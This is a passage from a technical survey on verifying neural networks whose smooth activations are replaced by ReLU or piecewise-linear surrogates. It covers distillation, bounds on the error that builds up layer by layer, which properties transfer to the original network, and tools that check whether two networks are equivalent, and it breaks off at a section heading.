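To get better results, Lomeli and colleagues also had to change the earlier training. Whenever a pre-activation was negative, they chose at random between SiLU and ReLU, so that the network had already been trained with ReLU's zeros before the switch. In their best version, shown in the table, they chose SiLU 30% of the time and used only ReLU for the last 5% of the steps.

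| Activation during training | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 3 billion parameters | Average benchmark score, 1.5 billion | Average benchmark score, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 | 44.1% | 48.6% |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 45.1% | 50.9% |

Training with ReLU throughout raised the loss by 1.8% for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger one. Training with the mixture and then with ReLU removed about 60% of that increase for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The final ReLU phase was essential. When Lomeli and colleagues skipped it and ran the smaller model with ReLU, the loss was 2.305. Lengthening the phase did not help. In a version that chose SiLU half the time, the loss was 2.144 with 5% of the steps in ReLU and 2.155 with 20%.

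Lomeli and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary ReLU training to dead neurons, whose incoming weights have shrunk almost to zero and which contribute nothing. Pretraining with SiLU prevented them. This would make more work for a verifier, since working neurons may need splits and dead ones never do. The method also has to start at pretraining, so it cannot help someone who has only a finished SiLU model.

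### Distilling a smooth network into a ReLU network

Distillation replaces the whole network. The designer keeps the original as a teacher and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. For a network that outputs numbers, such as a steering angle, the student s can minimise its average squared distance from the teacher t over n sample inputs:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖s(xᵢ) − t(xᵢ)‖².

For a classifier, the student is usually trained to match the teacher's full list of class probabilities, which contains more information than the correct label because it includes the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong class. The student can use ReLU even if the teacher uses GELU, and it can have fewer layers or leave out operations that a verifier does not support. It can also start from the teacher's weights, in which case distillation is another way to fine-tune the network after swapping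 its activations.

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) used distillation to make verification feasible. Their tool, R4V, removes or shrinks layers of a network as the designer specifies, then trains the smaller network to imitate the original. They tested it on DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. Each of ten properties required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded human angle as long as no pixel value changed by more than 2.

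On the original network, the verifier Neurify ran for an average of 339 minutes per property and returned "unknown" every time. After Shriver and colleagues removed three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, Neurify proved all ten properties of the resulting student network in about 41 minutes each. In a further experiment, they looked for a student closer to the original that could still be verified within three hours per property.

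| Layers removed | Neurons | Mean squared difference from the original | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 |
| two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 |
| four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10 |
| all but one computation layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 |

The best student has 98% of the original's neurons, so its size alone cannot explain why it was much easier to verify. Removing two convolutional layers cut more neurons but left four properties unproved. The designer has to find a good combination by trial and error, and each student took about 11 hours to train.

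The smallest student passed every property although it was a poor copy of the original. It is easy to prove that the steering angle changes little when a network hardly responds to the image. A network that always steered straight ahead would satisfy every property whose recorded angle is within 10 degrees of straight. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in classifiers by counting only inputs that the network also classifies correctly.

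Shriver and colleagues accepted any student whose mean squared difference from the original was below 0.01. The original's error against the human driver was 0.008, so an accepted student could differ from the original by more than the original differed from the human.

R4V was less successful on DroNet, a drone controller with over 475,000 neurons. The verifier Planet could not settle any of 20 properties when given a day for each. After Shriver and colleagues removed most of the layers and shrank the input image from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, Planet settled three. ERAN, a faster verifier, proved eight of the 20 properties for another student network and reported the other 12 as false. Some of those 12 violations may be spurious because ERAN overestimates the range of possible outputs.

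These experiments changed the architecture without replacing smooth activations with ReLU. They show that a student can be much easier to verify than its teacher, but do not estimate the accuracy lost by distilling a GELU network into a ReLU one.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two networks behave alike. Shvetsov and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 94.03% of the test images correctly before conversion and 93.05% after it. The two versions must therefore both be right on at least 87.08% of the images, but they could disagree on all the others. By the same calculation, the two versions of the MLP are certain to agree on only 3.04% of the images. The true agreement is probably much higher, since a short fine-tuning run starts from the original weights, but measuring it requires comparing the two networks image by image.

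A converted network that agrees with the original on every test input could still differ from it between those inputs, where an attacker would search. Fine-tuning and distillation both reduce an average error over samples, which can be small even when the two networks differ greatly on a few inputs. Fine-tuning on ordinary images may also weaken robustness that the original gained from adversarial training, so a designer should probably continue adversarial training while fine-tuning such a network.

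If the converted network is the one in use, a proof about it applies directly, even where it differs from the original. But earlier evidence about the original, such as months of road tests, does not automatically carry over to the converted network. If the original stays in use, one must also show that the proved property holds for it, which accuracy figures cannot establish.

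## When a proof about the surrogate holds for the smooth network

A transfer argument needs a bound on how far the outputs of the surrogate and the smooth network can differ in the region X. This bound is easy to derive when the networks have the same weights and biases and differ only in their activation functions. Retraining changes the weights too, so comparing the networks then requires other methods. The bound grows quickly with depth. In a network with two hidden layers, it is already too loose for most purposes if ReLU replaces GELU, but it is still usable if the replacement fits GELU closely.

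### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Let g be the smooth activation and ĝ its piecewise-linear replacement. Feed the same input to both networks and pick a neuron in hidden layer k. Its pre-activation is z in the smooth network and ẑ in the surrogate. Adding and subtracting ĝ(z) gives

|g(z) − ĝ(ẑ)| ≤ |g(z) − ĝ(z)| + |ĝ(z) − ĝ(ẑ)|.

The first term on the right is the difference between the two activation functions at the same point, so it is at most the approximation error ε. The second is the difference between the values of ĝ at two points, so it is at most L|z − ẑ|, where L is the Lipschitz constant of ĝ, the absolute slope of its steepest segment.

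The pre-activations z and ẑ differ only because the previous layer's outputs differ. If each of those outputs is off by at most eₖ₋₁, then |z − ẑ| ≤ ‖Wₖ‖eₖ₋₁. Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the infinity-norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. The new error is therefore

eₖ ≤ L‖Wₖ‖eₖ₋₁ + ε.

Both networks start from the same input, so e₀ = 0. The output layer has no activation, so it only multiplies the error by its norm. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same recursion for any two networks whose corresponding layers differ by a bounded amount, so ε can also include, for example, a bound on each layer's rounding error.

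Suppose a GELU network has two hidden layers and all three of its weight matrices have infinity-norm 2. With ReLU as the replacement, L = 1 and ε = 0.17, so

e₁ ≤ 0.17

e₂ ≤ 2 × 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.51

output error ≤ 2 × 0.51 = 1.02.

For a fitted surrogate with a gap of 0.001, the same steps give 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006. These figures assume that the steepest segment has slope 1. GELU's slope reaches 1.13, and a fit that follows it raises the last figure to about 0.0065. The fit needs about 22 segments per neuron, compared with two for ReLU. Shifting ReLU down by 0.085 halves its output error to 0.51.

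Similar arguments apply when verifying a smaller copy of a network. *DeepAbstract* (2020) computes the output error of a reduced network and uses it to extend a robustness proof to the original. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) replaces some neurons with linear combinations of others and uses each activation's Lipschitz constant to track how the resulting error propagates.

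### The range over which the gap must hold

The term |g(z) − ĝ(z)| depends on z, the smooth network's pre-activation, so the bound on the approximation error must hold for every value z can take. That range may be wider than the one the verifier computed for the surrogate. The wider range doesn't matter for ReLU and GELU, because the two functions differ by at most 0.170 on the whole real line.

A fit made on a limited interval can have a much larger error outside it. For example, the optimal five-segment sigmoid fit on [−7, 7] has an error of 0.0108. If its last segment continues to z = 20, it reaches about 1.17 there, while the sigmoid is almost exactly 1. That gap is about sixteen times the error on [−7, 7].

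One remedy is to run interval arithmetic on the smooth network over X and fit the activation on the resulting ranges. Another is to widen the surrogate's ranges at each layer by ‖Wₖ‖eₖ₋₁, the most the smooth and surrogate pre-activations can differ. Bournez and colleagues use similarly widened ranges in their proofs. A third is to choose a replacement whose error bound holds everywhere. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), whose method for computing on encrypted data needs guaranteed bounds, gives piecewise-polynomial approximations with a known error at every real input, for activations that approach straight lines in both directions.

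*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference the other way, by adding and subtracting g(ẑ). The recursion then uses the smooth activation's Lipschitz constant and the gap at the surrogate's pre-activation. In the ReLU example, the output bound becomes 1.11 instead of 1.02 because GELU is steeper than ReLU. Both versions are valid, but it is invalid to combine the surrogate's slope with a gap measured only over the surrogate's range.

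### How large a margin is enough

If each logit differs by at most e between the surrogate and the smooth network, the margin between the correct class and a rival can shrink by up to 2e, because the correct class's logit may be e lower in the smooth network and the rival's e higher. A classification therefore also holds for the smooth network throughout X if the surrogate's margin exceeds 2e at every point of X.

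Li and colleagues state this rule for pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed, but they use only the bound on the output difference in their argument. They also show that if the surrogate's smallest margin over X is −2e or lower, the original network is not robust. If that margin is between −2e and 2e, it doesn't determine whether the original network is robust.

In the worked example, ReLU requires a margin above 2.04 and the close fit a margin above 0.012. Bounding the margin directly, instead of bounding each logit separately, often lowers the requirement. Let w_c and w_t be the rows of the last weight matrix for the correct class and a rival. The margin changes by at most ‖w_c − w_t‖₁ times the error in the last hidden layer, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If each row has an absolute sum of 2, ‖w_c − w_t‖₁ can be as large as 4, which gives the same 2.04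 for ReLU. If it is only 1.5, a margin of 0.77 is enough.

The rule also determines how close the fit must be. If the smooth network's true smallest margin is m > 0, the surrogate's is at least m − 2e, which exceeds 2e when e < m/4. For m = 0.1 in the example network, e must be below 0.025, so the gap must be below about 0.004, and GELU needs about 11 segments. If m is zero, no fit is close enough, because of the same tie that makes case-splitting fail on sigmoid networks.

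### Depth and local ranges

When all norms equal 2 and slopes are at most 1, the error bound roughly doubles with each extra layer. The last column of the table gives the number of segments, calculated with the segment formula for GELU, that would keep the output error at 0.05. This error is small enough for a surrogate margin just above 0.1.

| Hidden layers | Output error as a multiple of ε | With ReLU, ε = 0.17 | With a fit, ε = 0.001 | Segments per neuron for an output error of 0.05 |
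|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.02 | 0.006 | 8 |
| 5 | 62 | 10.5 | 0.062 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 348 | 2.0 | 144 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 357,000 | 2,100 | 4,600 |

A norm of 2 is also low, since a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of typical size 0.1 has an absolute sum of 10. But if L‖Wₖ‖ stays below 1, the error stops growing. With norms of 0.5 and slopes of at most 1, the output error is at most ε at any depth.

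These figures overstate the real difference, often by a lot, for two reasons that Schwartz and colleagues identify. The recursion uses the steepest slope everywhere, even if a neuron's actual inputs fall where the function is nearly flat. It also uses absolute values of the weights, so errors that would cancel each other add up instead.

Local ranges help with the first cause. For a small region X, interval arithmetic gives each neuron its own range, and the recursion can use the gap and slope over that range. The gap between ReLU and GELU is at most 0.17, but it falls to 0.046 at a distance of 2 from zero and 0.004 at a distance of 3. If every pre-activation in the example stayed at least 2 away from zero, the output error would fall from 1.02 to 0.27. A neuron that is inactive under ReLU for both z and ẑ also has slope 0, so it passes on none of the earlier error.

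Exact verification is necessary when some neurons have pre-activation ranges that cross zero, but unfortunately ReLU approximates GELU poorly near zero. If all pre-activations stay away from zero, the ReLU surrogate has no neurons to split, and an exact verifier is hardly needed.

Schwartz and colleagues use the neuron-by-neuron version to decide how many segments each neuron gets. Expanding their recursion bounds the output error by Σ Sⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is neuron j's gap and Sⱼ measures how strongly an error there can affect the output. For a fixed total number of segments, they minimise this sum by dynamic programming, so that influential neurons get closer fits. This allocation can work well even when the bound is loose, because it only requires the relative sizes of the Sⱼ to be roughly right. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, it consistently gave narrower output bounds than giving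 every neuron the same number of segments.

### Which properties carry over

Any property that limits output values can carry over to the smooth network if the verifier proves a slightly stronger version for the surrogate. In the table, e is the bound on the difference between the two networks in each output.

| Claim about the smooth network | What to prove about the surrogate |
|---|---|
| The output stays between a and b | It stays between a + e and b − e |
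| Class c scores higher than class t | The margin exceeds 2e |
| A weighted sum of outputs c · y is at most d | c · y is at most d − ‖c‖₁e |
| If the output at x is at least p, the output at a nearby x′ is at least q | If it is at least p − e at x, it is at least q + e at x′ |
| The outputs at x and x′ differ by at most κ | They differ by at most κ − 2e |
| The output never decreases as some input increases | No bound on values is enough |
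| The derivative or Lipschitz constant is at most some number | No bound on values is enough |

For instance, if e is half a degree, the verifier must prove that the surrogate's steering angle stays within 9.5 degrees of a reference to show that the smooth network's angle stays within 10. In the fourth row, the verifier must also weaken the premise, because the smooth network may reach p at an input where the surrogate does not quite reach it.

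Proofs of the properties in the last two rows can fail to hold for the smooth function even when the surrogate is very close to it. Between z = −6 and z = −4, ReLU and GELU differ by at most 0.00013, but ReLU is constant while GELU decreases the whole way. A verifier would correctly prove that ReLU never decreases, and the claim would be false for GELU. A Lipschitz bound can fail in the same way. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but GELU rises by 1.11 as z goes from 1 to 2.

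A bound on the difference between two functions' values limits the difference between their average slopes over an interval, but not between their slopes at a point. If the functions differ by at most e, their average slopes between points a distance d apart differ by at most 2e/d. For e = 0.006, that limit is 0.12 when d = 0.1 but 12 when d = 0.001, and it grows without bound as d approaches zero.

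A close fit approximates the smooth curve's slopes less accurately than its values. When the best segment has error ε, its slope is off by up to about 2√(ε|g″|), which for GELU near zero is 0.056 at ε = 0.001. Doubling the number of segments divides the value error by four but the slope error only by two. A second recursion could carry slope errors through the layers, but bounding the smooth network's derivatives directly avoids the surrogate.

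Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, compute such bounds for networks whose activations are twice differentiable and never decrease. This covers tanh and sigmoid but not GELU and SiLU, which decrease on some inputs. The simplest bound on the Lipschitz constant multiplies the weight norms by the activation's steepest slope. For f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x), written as a network with two hidden neurons, this bound is 2, though f is always zero. Sharifi and Fazlyab split each tanh into the line z/2 and a remainder whose slope lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The linear parts cancel, and only the remainders go through the product of norms, so the bound drops to 1. They also note that slope bounds can be much tighter when restricted to the pre-activations that X can produce.

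### Controllers that run for many steps

A controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Small differences at each step between the smooth controller and its surrogate can therefore accumulate over a run.

Suppose that, with the surrogate in control, one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most Λ, and that a change of e in the control signal moves the next state by at most Be. Starting from the same state, the two systems are then at most

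Be(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᵀ⁻¹)

apart after T steps. With B = 1, e = 0.006 and T = 50, this is 0.06 for Λ = 0.9, 0.30 for Λ = 1 and 7.0 for Λ = 1.1. The error bound e also has to hold at every state that the smooth controller can reach in those 50 steps. Bournez and colleagues use the same sum when they extend their approximation to repeated runs of one network. In their construction each step can multiply an error by 4, so an error of ε becomes about 4ᵏε after k steps.

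One kind of proof avoids this sum. It applies when the controller picks one of a few actions, as ACAS Xu does, and the surrogate's margin exceeds 2e at every state it reaches. Both networks then pick the same first action, reach the same second state, pick the same action there, and so on, so their runs are identical.

The other kind of proof uses an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose a verifier proves that one step with the surrogate takes every state in the set to a point inside the set and at least a distance Be from its boundary. Then one step with the smooth controller from any state in the set also ends in the set. The same argument applies at every later step, so the approximation error does not accumulate and the guarantee has no time limit.

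### Testing a counterexample and testing a proof

Running the smooth network on a counterexample found with the surrogate shows whether the violation is real, however poorly the surrogate approximates the network. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier has to refine the surrogate or search elsewhere.

Verifying the surrogate does not prove anything about the smooth network, however large the surrogate's margin, unless there is a proved upper bound on the difference between the two networks over the input set X. Measuring the difference on test inputs does not provide this bound, because the largest difference found in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest difference in X.

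Spurious counterexamples can also reveal mistakes in the bound. If the surrogate scores the wrong class more than 2e above the correct one, the smooth network must also score the wrong class higher. If running the smooth network on that input shows otherwise, e is too small, perhaps because someone measured the gap over too narrow a range. Smaller violations can be spurious even when e is correct.

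### Published verifications without an error bound

In *Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Lobo, Finger and Preto verified an approximation of a network and drew conclusions about the network itself. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and had learned XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. They sampled its output at 250 random points and fitted flat pieces by least squares, which produced three pieces. They joined these with four triangles to form a continuous function, then checked the result with a solver for a many-valued logic.

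The robustness property was that if the network gives a probability of at least 0.75, it still gives at least 0.5 after each input moves by up to a fixed amount. The solver proved this for movements of up to 0.25 and refuted it for 0.3. Lobo and colleagues concluded that the network itself is "fairly robust" and still gives at least 0.5 for movements of 0.25. This does not follow, because they do not bound the difference between the network and the seven-piece function. Least squares minimises the error at the sampled points but allows large errors between them.

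If they had known that the approximation differed from the network by at most 0.05, they could have proved the property for the network by proving that the approximation stays above 0.55 whenever it starts at 0.70 or more. With only two inputs, they could probably have found such a bound with little computation by dividing the input square into small boxes and bounding the difference on each.

Lobo and colleagues also report that the network can output each of the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. These claims are much easier to establish for the smooth network. It is continuous, so it takes every value between any two of its outputs. One input with an output of at most 0.1 and another with an output of at least 0.9 would confirm all nine claims.

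*A study on linear piece wise approximation of Neural Networks* (Pevidor, 2022), a longer account of the same project, cites a theorem that every continuous function from the unit cube to [0, 1] has an arbitrarily close piecewise-linear approximation. The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but it is no evidence that a regression on 250 points has found one.

Schwartz and colleagues come much closer to a complete argument. They give an error recursion and include each neuron's gap in the verification problem, but their implementation measures the gap only on a grid of 1,000 points per activation. They describe a correction for the error between grid points but left it out of the experiments because they judged it negligible in the cases they checked by hand. The chord formula gives a correction of about 0.00002 for GELU on an interval of width 14, but their networks learn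 a separate curve for each unit, and some of those curves may bend more sharply than GELU. The omission probably changed the results little, but it leaves the reported bounds unproved.

### Moving a question with a tolerance from ReLU to smooth activations

Bournez and colleagues prove a transfer theorem for δ-robust verification, which allows a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and may answer "no" only if every output is more than 2δ away.

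The theorem applies to ReLU networks in which each layer updates one of k stored numbers and copies the rest. It turns any such question about one of these networks into a question about a smooth network with k + 2 neurons per layer. To copy a number, a neuron scales it down to a small range where the activation is almost linear, then scales the result back up. The two extra neurons approximate the ReLU. Bournez and colleagues choose the precision of each layer so that the two networks' final outputs differ by at most δ/4, which follows from a recursion like the one above.

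They then enlarge the forbidden set by δ and ask the question about the smooth network with a tolerance of δ/4. If the ReLU network has an output within δ of the original forbidden set, the smooth network has one within 5δ/4 of it, which is within δ/4 of the enlarged set, so the answer is still "yes". If every ReLU output is more than 2δ from the original set, it is more than δ from the enlarged one. Every smooth output is then more than 3δ/4 from the enlarged set, and a "no" only requires more than δ/2. The answer is therefore the same for both networks in each case, but the tolerance for the smooth network is a quarter of the original.

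The construction is meant to show that smooth networks are hard to verify. It converts a ReLU network into a smooth one quickly, so a fast way to verify smooth networks would also be a fast way to verify ReLU networks. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard even when they are four neurons wide, so verifying smooth networks of width six is NP-hard too, for any of the common smooth activations. The theorem starts from a ReLU network and builds a new smooth one to match, so it does not transfer a proof from a surrogate to an already trained network.

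For a given trained network, the layer recursion can justify applying the surrogate's result to the smooth network, which the theorem does not do. Suppose the recursion shows that the surrogate's outputs are within δ/2 of the smooth network's, using the theorem's measure of distance. An exact verifier then checks whether any surrogate output comes within 3δ/2 of the forbidden set. If one does, the smooth network has an output within 2δ of the set, so "yes" is acceptable. If none does, every smooth output is more than δ away, so "no" is acceptable. The close fit in the worked example has an output error of 0.006 per logit, which is small enough to answer questions about a single output with a tolerance of δ = 0.012.

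The second half of Bournez and colleagues' result, that the problem is in NP, holds because counterexamples are easy to test. Whenever the answer is "yes", some input with a short description shows it, and a checker only has to evaluate the smooth network at that input to within δ/4. For a network that runs repeatedly, this works when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. With exponentially many steps, the required precision grows too fast for the argument to work. They leave that case open, along with whether the theorem extends to softmax and attention.

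## Comparing the two networks, or deploying the surrogate itself

The layer recursion assumes that the two networks have the same weights, so it no longer applies after fine-tuning or distillation. Even a slight change in the weights can have a larger effect than the activation error. For example, if fine-tuning moves each of a neuron's 100 incoming weights by 0.001, and the values they multiply can be as large as 3, the pre-activation can shift by up to 0.3, nearly twice the largest gap between GELU and ReLU.

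One remedy is to compare the two finished networks directly over every input in the region. The other is to deploy the surrogate itself, which makes the comparison unnecessary.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a region X if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, where the norm is usually the largest difference in any single output. This ε limits the difference between outputs, so it corresponds to e in the transfer rules, not to the gap between two activation functions. The networks are top-1 equivalent on X if, for every x in X, both give their highest score to the same class.

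ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence do not imply each other. The logits (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) differ by 0.01 but give different classes, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) differ by 99 but give the same class. Under ε-equivalence, any limit on the outputs that the surrogate satisfies with enough margin also holds for the original network. Top-1 equivalence transfers the surrogate's classification without requiring a margin, but it rarely holds over a large region, because the two networks would need exactly the same decision boundaries there.

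In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes proving ε-equivalence coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proves the same for top-1 equivalence. Comparison cannot be easier in general because ordinary verification is a special case of it. If f₂ outputs 0 everywhere, for example, ε-equivalence means that f₁'s outputs stay between −ε and ε. Any speedup has to come from the similarity between the two networks.

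### How equivalence checkers work

The simplest way to compare the networks is to feed them the same input and subtract their outputs. The combination is called a product network, and any verifier that supports its activations can bound its output. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) encodes both networks as logical constraints and adds a constraint that negates the desired property, such as requiring some output to differ by at least ε or the top classes to differ. Any solution is a counterexample to the property. The two networks can have different architectures.

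Without case-splitting, however, a product network gives poor bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing a network with itself. The network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. The second ReLU can be active or inactive, so the method encloses it in a band between two parallel lines. Because it does this separately for each copy, it must allow for one copy to be at the top of its band while the other is at the bottom. It therefore bounds the difference between −1 and 1, although the true difference is always 0. Even the narrowest possible band would only halve this range.

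Differential verification avoids the problem by bounding the difference itself at every layer. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two networks' values after some layer, and let Δ = h₁ − h₂. After the next affine step, the difference is

Δ′ = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)h₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the other two add the effect of the change in weights and biases. At a ReLU, the new difference lies between 0 and the old one, because ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1. When a network is compared with itself, Δ starts at 0 and stays 0, so the bound is exact.

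VeryDiff, a 2024 tool by Teuber and colleagues, stores these bounds as zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients vary independently between −1 and 1. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between them. Each ReLU in a pair may be active, inactive or undetermined, which gives nine combinations, and VeryDiff handles six of them without adding new error. If the final bound is too large, it cuts the input region in half and tries again, but this process is not guaranteed to finish.

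Geometric path enumeration, the 2021 method, is exact for ReLU networks. It sends a star set through the first network, splitting it as Antal and colleagues do. It then sends the part of the input region that belongs to each piece through the second network, splitting again. Both networks are affine on each final piece, so a linear program finds the largest difference between their outputs. When the networks are very similar, matching ReLUs switch at almost the same inputs, which creates very thin pieces on which linear-programming solvers can give unreliable answers.

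### What the checkers have proved

Teuber and colleagues tested their 2021 tool, NNEquiv, against MILPEquiv, which encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program. Some of the second networks were retrained versions of the first, and others were student networks trained to imitate it.

| Networks compared | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1_1 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 hours |
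| ACAS Xu 1_1 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1_2 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1_2 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digit classifiers | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digit classifiers, four pairs | top-1 | 13 to 707 s | 4 to 386 s |

The digit classifiers take images of only 8 by 8 pixels as input, and a tolerance of 15 is very loose, because a robustness proof would need a margin above 30 to carry over from one network to the other. The ACAS Xu results are more useful because they show that an exact method can compare networks with quite different weights, at least when there are only five inputs.

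ReluDiff, an earlier differential tool, was fast when the second network was the first with its weights truncated to fewer bits, which changed each weight by about 0.00009 on average. On the retrained copies, where the average change was about 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out at tight tolerances. A network converted to ReLU and briefly fine-tuned probably lies between these extremes, so the size of the weight change is worth measuring before choosing a checker.

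VeryDiff's tests used pruned networks, some of them trained further after pruning. The table gives the number of equivalences each tool proved. Marabou is another general-purpose verifier.

| Benchmark | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 110 | 37 |
| Digit classifiers, ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 10 | 0 |

Every tool ran on a single processor core with two minutes per query. α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, so the comparison probably understates what it can do. It also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on the digit classifiers (110 to 62). VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many digit queries with differential zonotopes as without them, which is cleaner evidence than the comparison between tools.

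Differential zonotopes did not help with top-1 equivalence and slowed the tool down. Teuber and colleagues argue that any differential method has this limitation. Suppose the analysis shows that the margin between two classes changes by at most 0.1 from one network to the other. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the first network's margin is 0, and there the second network's margin could be −0.1. A tighter bound would help only if it ruled out every decrease.

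They therefore propose δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires agreement only where a trusted reference network gives its top class a softmax probability of at least δ. Every other class then has a probability of at most 1 − δ, so the reference network's margin is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If each logit differs between the two networks by less than half this margin (about 1.1), the second network must choose the same class. This is the 2e rule with the margin expressed as a probability. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 δ-top-1 equivalence queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

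### Comparing a smooth network with a surrogate

All these experiments compare ReLU networks with each other. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* extends VeryDiff to compare a GELU network with a copy that uses polynomial activations. Like Schwartz and colleagues, the extended tool separates the difference after each activation into the approximation error and the change in the smooth activation between the two pre-activations. It encloses the second part between two parallel lines instead of using only a Lipschitz constant, so some errors can still cancel in later layers. The bound does not require the replacement activation to be a polynomial, so it should also work for a piecewise-linear one. The affine step already allows the two networks to have different weights, so the same method would also apply to a fine-tuned surrogate. None of the works discussed here tests either case.

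For polynomials, such bounds hold for the whole input space, not just a small box around one image.

| GELU network | Outputs seen on the data | Polynomial degree | Proved bound on the difference | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 96 neurons | −4.5 to 2.9 | 27 | 0.000004 | 0.000008 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 119 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 119 | 0.046 | 0.09 |
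| CIFAR-10, smaller | −13.9 to 17.2 | 247 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | −14.7 to 20.3 | 247 | 18.6 | 37 |

The bounds for the digit classifiers are tight enough for almost any purpose. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the required margin is wider than the range of outputs seen on the data, so the bound is useless for classification.

A surrogate with only a few segments would give a looser bound than these high-degree polynomials, which follow GELU very closely. The same study's ReLU networks give a rough idea of how much looser, because polynomials fit ReLU's corner poorly. For the four-layer digit classifier, the bound with ReLU was 2.93, nearly 10,000 times as large as with GELU. The training also penalised large weights to keep the bounds tight, so an ordinary trained network might have looser bounds.

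### Is the argument circular?

Proving that the two networks are close means proving something about the smooth network. If a verifier knows the surrogate's exact output range and can prove that the smooth network's outputs stay within ε of the surrogate's, it has also bounded the smooth network's outputs, which is the task the surrogate was meant to avoid.

This objection would be decisive if the comparison had to be exact. Bournez and colleagues list results by Wurm showing that exact verification with arctan or the exponential linear unit is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that is NP-hard and probably not in NP. The same holds for hard-swish, squared ReLU and any other activation that coincides with a nonlinear polynomial on some interval.

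But a transfer argument needs only an upper bound on the difference, and a bound several times too large can still be useful. Suppose the smooth network's true margin on X is 0.5, and bounding the network directly shows only that the margin is at least −3. A differential method might prove that no logit differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.05, even if the true maximum difference is 0.005. The surrogate's margin is then at least 0.4, which an exact verifier can prove given enough time, and the transfer needs a margin of only 0.1. The direct bound fails because it adds up the errors from enclosing large, partly cancelling signals. The difference starts at zero and grows only through small terms, so its bound accumulates less error.

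The differential method can therefore handle the curves, where a rough answer is enough, while the exact verifier handles the combinations of segments, which need a precise answer. A single proof that the two networks are close over the whole input space can also be reused for thousands of robustness queries.

This advantage disappears when the two networks are no longer similar. Retraining enlarges the (W₁ − W₂)h₂ term, additional layers amplify it, and a student with a different number of layers has no matching neurons to subtract. Bounding the difference can then be harder than bounding the smooth network alone, because the checker must analyse both networks and pairing them no longer helps. The surrogate is also unnecessary if direct bounds on the smooth network already prove the property. It is most useful for properties whose margins are too small for direct bounds but larger than twice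 the proved difference.

A checker can tighten a loose difference bound by splitting the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of one ReLU network on nearby inputs. It splits on whether a neuron's value is higher in one run than in the other, instead of on whether the neuron is active. On 817 queries, this worked better than splitting on individual neurons. The same split could help when comparing two networks, but it leaves the method incomplete.

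### Deploying the surrogate

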